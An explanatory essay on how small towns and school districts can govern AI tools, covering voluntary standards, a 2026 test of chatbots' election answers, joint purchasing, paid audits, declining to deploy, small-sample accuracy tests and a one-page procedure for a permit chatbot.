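The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. Taxpayers fund it and anyone can read it for free. NIST consulted companies, universities and campaign groups while drafting it, but made the final decisions itself. The framework is still exposed to political pressure. In July 2025 the White House recommended in its AI action plan that the framework's references to misinformation, diversity and climate change be removed.

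The NIST AI Risk Management Framework divides the work into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. A town could use them as the agenda for a one-hour meeting about a permit chatbot. The staff would decide who may approve the tool, whom a wrong answer could hurt, how to test it, and what to do when it fails. They would also have to choose an acceptable error rate, because the framework doesn't set one.

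ISO 42001 sets out how an organisation should manage its AI work. Committees of experts from national standards bodies write ISO standards, and technology companies employ many of those experts. ISO charges for the text. A company can pay an outside auditor to certify that it meets the standard, but the certificate, like a SOC 2 audit, doesn't show that a chatbot gives correct answers. A town with one IT officer has little reason to seek certification itself, but it could ask whether a vendor has a certificate and which products the certificate covers.

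IEEE 3119-2025 fits a town's needs more closely because it covers how public bodies buy AI, from defining the problem to monitoring the contract. IEEE, a professional association for engineers, writes its standards in volunteer working groups that vendors' employees can join. A good purchasing process takes staff time, and a town that buys a chatbot with a credit card may not have a process that the standard could improve.

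Emily Royall ran nearly 30 technology pilots for the city of San Antonio. In *Cities Need a New Model for Incentivizing Responsible AI* (2025), she calls AI governance standards largely voluntary and unenforceable. She found no AI equivalent of the clear performance standards and independent laboratories that a city can rely on when it buys water treatment chemicals.

Legislatures can give a voluntary framework some legal weight. Texas's 2025 AI law offers a defence to some defendants who substantially comply with the most recent version of NIST's profile for generative AI, or with another recognised framework. The reference to NIST's profile is dynamic, but a public agency writes that profile.

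Silva and colleagues found that officials in the Pennsylvania survey wanted basic training and a chance to see what neighbouring governments were doing. The officials ranked written guidance well below both.

### Seven chatbots and the 2026 elections

Government institutes in the United States and Britain test advanced AI models at public expense. They concentrate on severe risks, such as help with cyberattacks, so a town can't use their results to find out how well a model answers questions about parking permits. Academic benchmarks come closer to everyday use, but they are general, and some have industry authors. Royall mentions TruthfulQA, which researchers at Oxford and OpenAI developed to test whether models give truthful answers.

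A test that NPR reported on 2 November 2026 was more useful to local officials. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned it, and Dewey Digital, part of the consultancy Dewey Square Group, ran it. The researchers asked seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini, common voter questions drawn from Google's search suggestions. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that they had collected 151,872 answers covering 63 close races by late October.

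In an October sample, 13.9 per cent of the answers on how to vote were inaccurate or outdated. In 5.9 per cent, the mistake could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Accuracy varied more by product than by question. One in three of Claude's voting answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. The products gave a refusal, an error or no answer to 32 per cent of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14 per cent of the same questions in English.

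A town clerk with no technical training could act on this comparison by stopping staff from using chatbots to answer voting questions and linking to the official election page instead. No vendor had an obvious reason to publish such a comparison, least of all one whose product did badly.

Anthropic objected to the method. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), spokesperson Michael Aciman pointed out that the testers had done part of the work through an API, which lets other software send questions to a model directly, so some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had separately compared Claude's API and web answers and found them comparable.

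Anthropic's point is fair in general. Experts who tested five models' election answers in 2024 also warned in the Las Vegas Sun that developer interfaces don't always give the same answers as the public chatbots. The nonprofit's comparison is the right kind of reply, but how much it settles depends on how many answers it includes. With only 50 from each route, for example, it couldn't reliably distinguish an error rate of one in three from one in four.

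The better interface for a town to test is the one its own product uses. If clerks type questions into Claude's website, the town needs results from the website. If the town buys a residents' chatbot from a small firm that builds on Claude, the firm probably uses the API, so the disputed results may be more relevant. They still wouldn't exactly match the chatbot's behavior, because the firm adds its own instructions and documents.

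The results also go out of date. Microsoft told NPR that it had improved Copilot's election answers, and Anthropic had recently changed the default instructions on Claude's website for people who ask how to vote. Fortune (2025) described a study of 16 million chatbot answers about the 2024 election, in which the traits that models associated with each candidate shifted over time, possibly in response to the news. In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, Metaxa and Engler (2026) argue for continuous monitoring, which a small town would have to get from somebody else.

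Error rates depend heavily on what the testers ask and how they mark the answers. In May 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* reported a Forum AI study in which nearly 36 per cent of answers about elections contained a factual error. The October test found a clear factual error rate of 5.1 per cent across all its questions. A town can't use either rate to estimate how often a chatbot will misquote a local detail such as its dog licence fee.

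A tester that is independent of vendors can still have other interests. The October research included questions based on attacks on Democratic candidates, with no matching set for Republicans. Dewey Digital's head also said that future AI strategies could learn much from the results, which could interest its clients. These interests matter more for questions about candidates than for questions about registration deadlines, because anyone can check a deadline against the official date.

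### Help from peers, associations and states

Small governments can get a good deal of practical help for free. Eslami, Heidari and colleagues (2025), in *Procuring Public-Sector AI*, interviewed 19 city employees and wrote a guide for local governments, with a grant from a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University. They recommend sorting tools by risk, so that a grammar checker doesn't get the same scrutiny as software that decides who receives a service. They also point to San José's assessment template and a Canadian government questionnaire with 51 questions about risks and 34 about reducing them. A town could use either without asking a vendor's permission. The GovAI Coalition also offers free templates.

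Professional associations know their members' work, but vendors often provide some of their funding. CoSN, which offers small districts free membership, had help from the technology companies CDW Education and Lightspeed Systems with its survey of school districts. The city managers' association ICMA hosts *AI at the Local Level*, a survey report by Tyler Technologies, which sells software to local governments. ICMA labels the report as sponsored content. Vendor involvement doesn't make the figures wrong, but a reader should check who paid before treating an association's advice as independent.

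The National League of Cities (NLC) runs a working group of mayors, council members and technology staff. NLC (2026) warns that cities without enough internal capacity risk relying more on vendors and having little oversight of their tools. Meetings with other towns are inexpensive and fit what the Pennsylvania officials asked for. But towns might copy one another's untested policies, much as states copied TeachAI's text.

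States could do more of the technical work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails for Student Safety* (2026) proposes that states set up programmes to help districts with AI purchases and hold vendors to account. It cites an AI camera system at a Baltimore County school that mistook a bag of crisps for a gun. One state engineer who understood such systems could advise dozens of districts that will never hire their own.

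In CoSN's survey of school technology leaders, 55 per cent wanted non-binding state guidance on student safety, 24 per cent wanted a list of approved options and 15 per cent wanted formal requirements. Some feared unfunded duties. The independence of a state's list also depends on who compiles it. Utah's school board, for example, has a partnership with Google.

The National Rural Health Association (2026) wants enforceable federal guidelines on transparency and accountability, partly because some rural facilities have little access to lawyers. Rural hospitals also can't safely rely on test results from elsewhere. Of the 14 predictive studies in *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States*, only one tested its model outside the place where researchers developed it.

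### Joint purchasing and paid audits

San Antonio has about 1.5 million residents, but it couldn't get vendors to accept its terms. Royall tried to put responsible AI requirements into the city's large purchases and found that the city "lacked market leverage". The requirements mattered because some systems trained on enclosed campuses in distant cities had often failed on San Antonio's streets during pilots.

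Royall proposes cooperative purchasing, in which many governments use one competitively awarded contract. They already buy staplers and cloud services this way through organisations such as Sourcewell and NASPO ValuePoint. If the shared contract sets a minimum accuracy and requires notice of updates, a town of 3,000 people gets terms it could not have negotiated on its own. This is the only option that adds both legal force and bargaining power.

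Cooperative purchasing has weaknesses. Cooperatives commonly charge vendors a percentage of their sales, which gives them a reason to sign and keep popular vendors. The lead government may have tested the product only on its own streets or residents. Eslami and colleagues warn that buying through another government's contract can bypass a town's normal review. A shared price list alone won't protect a town, so it should check whether the contract includes AI terms.

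A paid auditor can examine the exact product, but few small bodies could afford one. An auditor who charges $200 an hour and needs 80 hours would cost $16,000, more than the $12,000 a year that a town with 40 employees might pay for the tool itself. Twenty towns could split the audit for $800 each if their set-ups matched.

If the vendor pays for the audit instead, the town pays nothing, but the audit loses some of its independence. Royall notes that AI audits use varied methods and have no common standard, so a vendor could choose an auditor whose method suits its product. Before relying on such a report, a town should find out who chose the test questions and whether the auditor could publish a bad result. The vendor's next update could also make an expensive report obsolete.

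### Not deploying

A town can decline to use AI for a task, and this takes less expertise than any other option. It is most attractive for tasks where a mistake would be serious and hard to notice, such as ranking applications for emergency housing. The town keeps the delays and errors of its existing process, which may be considerable, but its staff understand them.

Only 1 per cent of the districts in CoSN's survey, which predates the moratoriums in New York City and Los Angeles, banned AI. A complete ban is hard to maintain in a small office because staff can open a free chatbot in a browser and vendors add AI features to software the town already owns. A ban therefore has to cover personal accounts, and somebody has to switch off the new features where the vendor allows it.

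A limited refusal is more practical. The town could allow AI for summarising public meetings but forbid it for decisions about individual residents until the tool has passed a test. If the vendor won't agree to a test, the ban stays. The town doesn't need bargaining power for this, because it is only deciding what its own employees may do.

### What a small test can show

A town can test a tool itself. Suppose a permit chatbot gives a seriously wrong answer with probability *p*. The chance that it answers *n* independent questions without a serious error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were 5 per cent, the chance of 60 answers without a serious error would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6 per cent. If the chatbot makes no serious errors in 60 answers, the town therefore has fairly strong evidence that the true rate is below 5 per cent.

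Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives an upper limit with 95 per cent confidence, which means that a tool with a higher error rate would produce a clean run less than one time in 20. At five minutes a question, the clerk's time adds up like this:

| Questions, all answered without a serious error | Error rate is probably below | Clerk's time |
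|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 per cent | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 60 | 5 per cent | 5 hours |
| 300 | 1 per cent | 25 hours |

The first row uses the exact formula, because 3/*n* is slightly too cautious when *n* is small. Even the last row may not be good enough, because a chatbot that answers 6,000 questions a year with an error rate just under 1 per cent could still mislead nearly 60 people.

Any town has time to run a small test, though it is much better at showing that a tool is bad than that it is good. A chatbot that gets one question in three wrong, as Claude did on the October voting questions, has a 96 per cent chance of making at least one mistake in eight questions. One that gets 13.9 per cent wrong, the average in that test, has a 95 per cent chance of making at least one mistake in 20.

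Even a good tool, with a true error rate of 1 per cent, would make at least one mistake in 60 questions about 45 per cent of the time. One mistake raises the upper limit on the error rate from 5 to about 8 per cent. Before starting, the town should decide how many questions to ask, what counts as a serious error and what it will do if it finds one. It shouldn't drop a question the tool got wrong or keep adding new ones until the result looks better.

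The calculation also depends on conditions that are easy to break:

- The questions have to be independent. If 60 questions all depend on one fee table, and the chatbot has read that table correctly, the town has tested little more than one thing 60 times.
- They have to be representative. The IT officer should draw them at random from real emails and calls, with residents' spelling mistakes left in. Questions that the vendor suggests won't do.
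- Somebody has to mark them correctly. A permit clerk who knows the rules should compare each answer with the town code, because a wrong answer can sound convincing.
- The system has to stay the same, including the model, the settings and the documents it searches.

If ten of the 60 questions are in Spanish and the chatbot answers all ten correctly, its error rate in Spanish could still be as high as 26 per cent. A town with many Spanish-speaking residents would need a separate test of 60 questions in Spanish, which would take another five hours and require a clerk who reads Spanish.

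An update can void the result because the 60 answers came from the old system. The new model may be better on average and still misread a fee table that the old one handled well. Repeating the old questions is a quick way to catch such errors. But if the vendor has seen those questions and corrected the answers one by one, a perfect score proves very little, so the town should keep its list private and add new questions each time. A change to the town's fees can also make the old result out of date, even if the vendor has changed nothing.

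### A procedure for a town with one IT officer

The town could turn all this into a one-page rule. This version uses a permit chatbot as the example:

> (1) The IT officer lists every AI tool that staff use for town work, including free ones, and records what staff may use each one for. (2) Staff who use the permit chatbot must follow the vendor's Administrator Guide, version of 1 March 2027, as a minimum. Any stricter town rule takes priority. (3) The town clerk keeps a copy of that version and posts it on the town's website. (4) The vendor must give 30 days' written notice of any change to the guide, the usage policy or the model, and must report security fixes as soon as it makes them. (5) The town administrator approves or rejects each change to the guide in writing. The IT officer may apply an urgent security fix first and report it within seven days. (6) Anyone who departs from the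 guide records what they did, why, who approved it and what happened. (7) The town reviews the chatbot on 1 March 2028, and sooner after a change of model or a serious error. If nobody completes the review by that date, staff stop using the chatbot.

Before the rule takes effect, the IT officer and a permit clerk would run the test of 60 questions.

The second step treats the vendor's guide as a minimum, so the town can still require a clerk to check any answer about a deadline. Naming the date keeps the town's rule from changing, but the software can still change, so the notice clause also covers the model.

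Step five names one official. In a federal survey, three-quarters of hospitals said that several entities were accountable for evaluating predictive AI, according to the federal health technology office (ASTP, 2025). A large hospital can manage that with committees. In a town hall with 12 employees, shared responsibility could easily mean that everyone assumes somebody else has read the update. The administrator will rely on the IT officer's advice, but naming the administrator means that a second person has to look at the change and that residents know whom to ask about it.

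The record of departures is based on the same idea as hospitals' right to adjust a manufacturer's maintenance schedule. It can justify a better local method or show that staff keep ignoring an instruction because it doesn't work. The town is still bound by its contract, so staff can depart from the vendor's advice on settings but not from a ban in the usage policy.

Most of these steps need no agreement from the vendor. The town can list its tools, name a version, appoint an official, keep records and set a review date whatever the vendor thinks. Three things may need bargaining power:

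- **Notice of changes.** Standard terms like OpenAI's don't promise notice of every update. Eslami and colleagues suggest that contracts also require vendors to disclose new AI features and let the city opt out, but a small customer may get neither. A joint contract is the best chance of obtaining both.
- **A public copy.** A guide that is already free online should cause little trouble, although the town should ask permission to repost it. If the vendor treats the guide as confidential, the town could publish its own summary of the rules staff must follow, as far as the contract allows.
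- **Time on the old version.** The administrator can reject a change to the guide, but a vendor that hosts the software can update it anyway. Unless the contract keeps the old version running, the town's only real choice is to accept the new one or stop.

If the vendor refuses to give notice, the IT officer can check its changelog on the first Monday of each month and put 20 questions to the chatbot. At 20 minutes for the changelog and five for each question, this takes two hours a month, or 24 hours a year. The first test takes another five hours, and the paperwork and annual review perhaps six, so the tool takes 35 hours of staff time in its first year. A dozen tools would take 420 hours, which one IT officer can't spare. The town would have to save the full procedure for the two or three tools that could do residents real harm, and only list the rest.

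If the vendor changes the model the day after a monthly check, the chatbot could give residents wrong deadlines for four weeks before anyone in the town hall notices. Unless the vendor promises to give notice of changes, the town shouldn't use the tool where four weeks of wrong answers could cause somebody to lose a home or a benefit.
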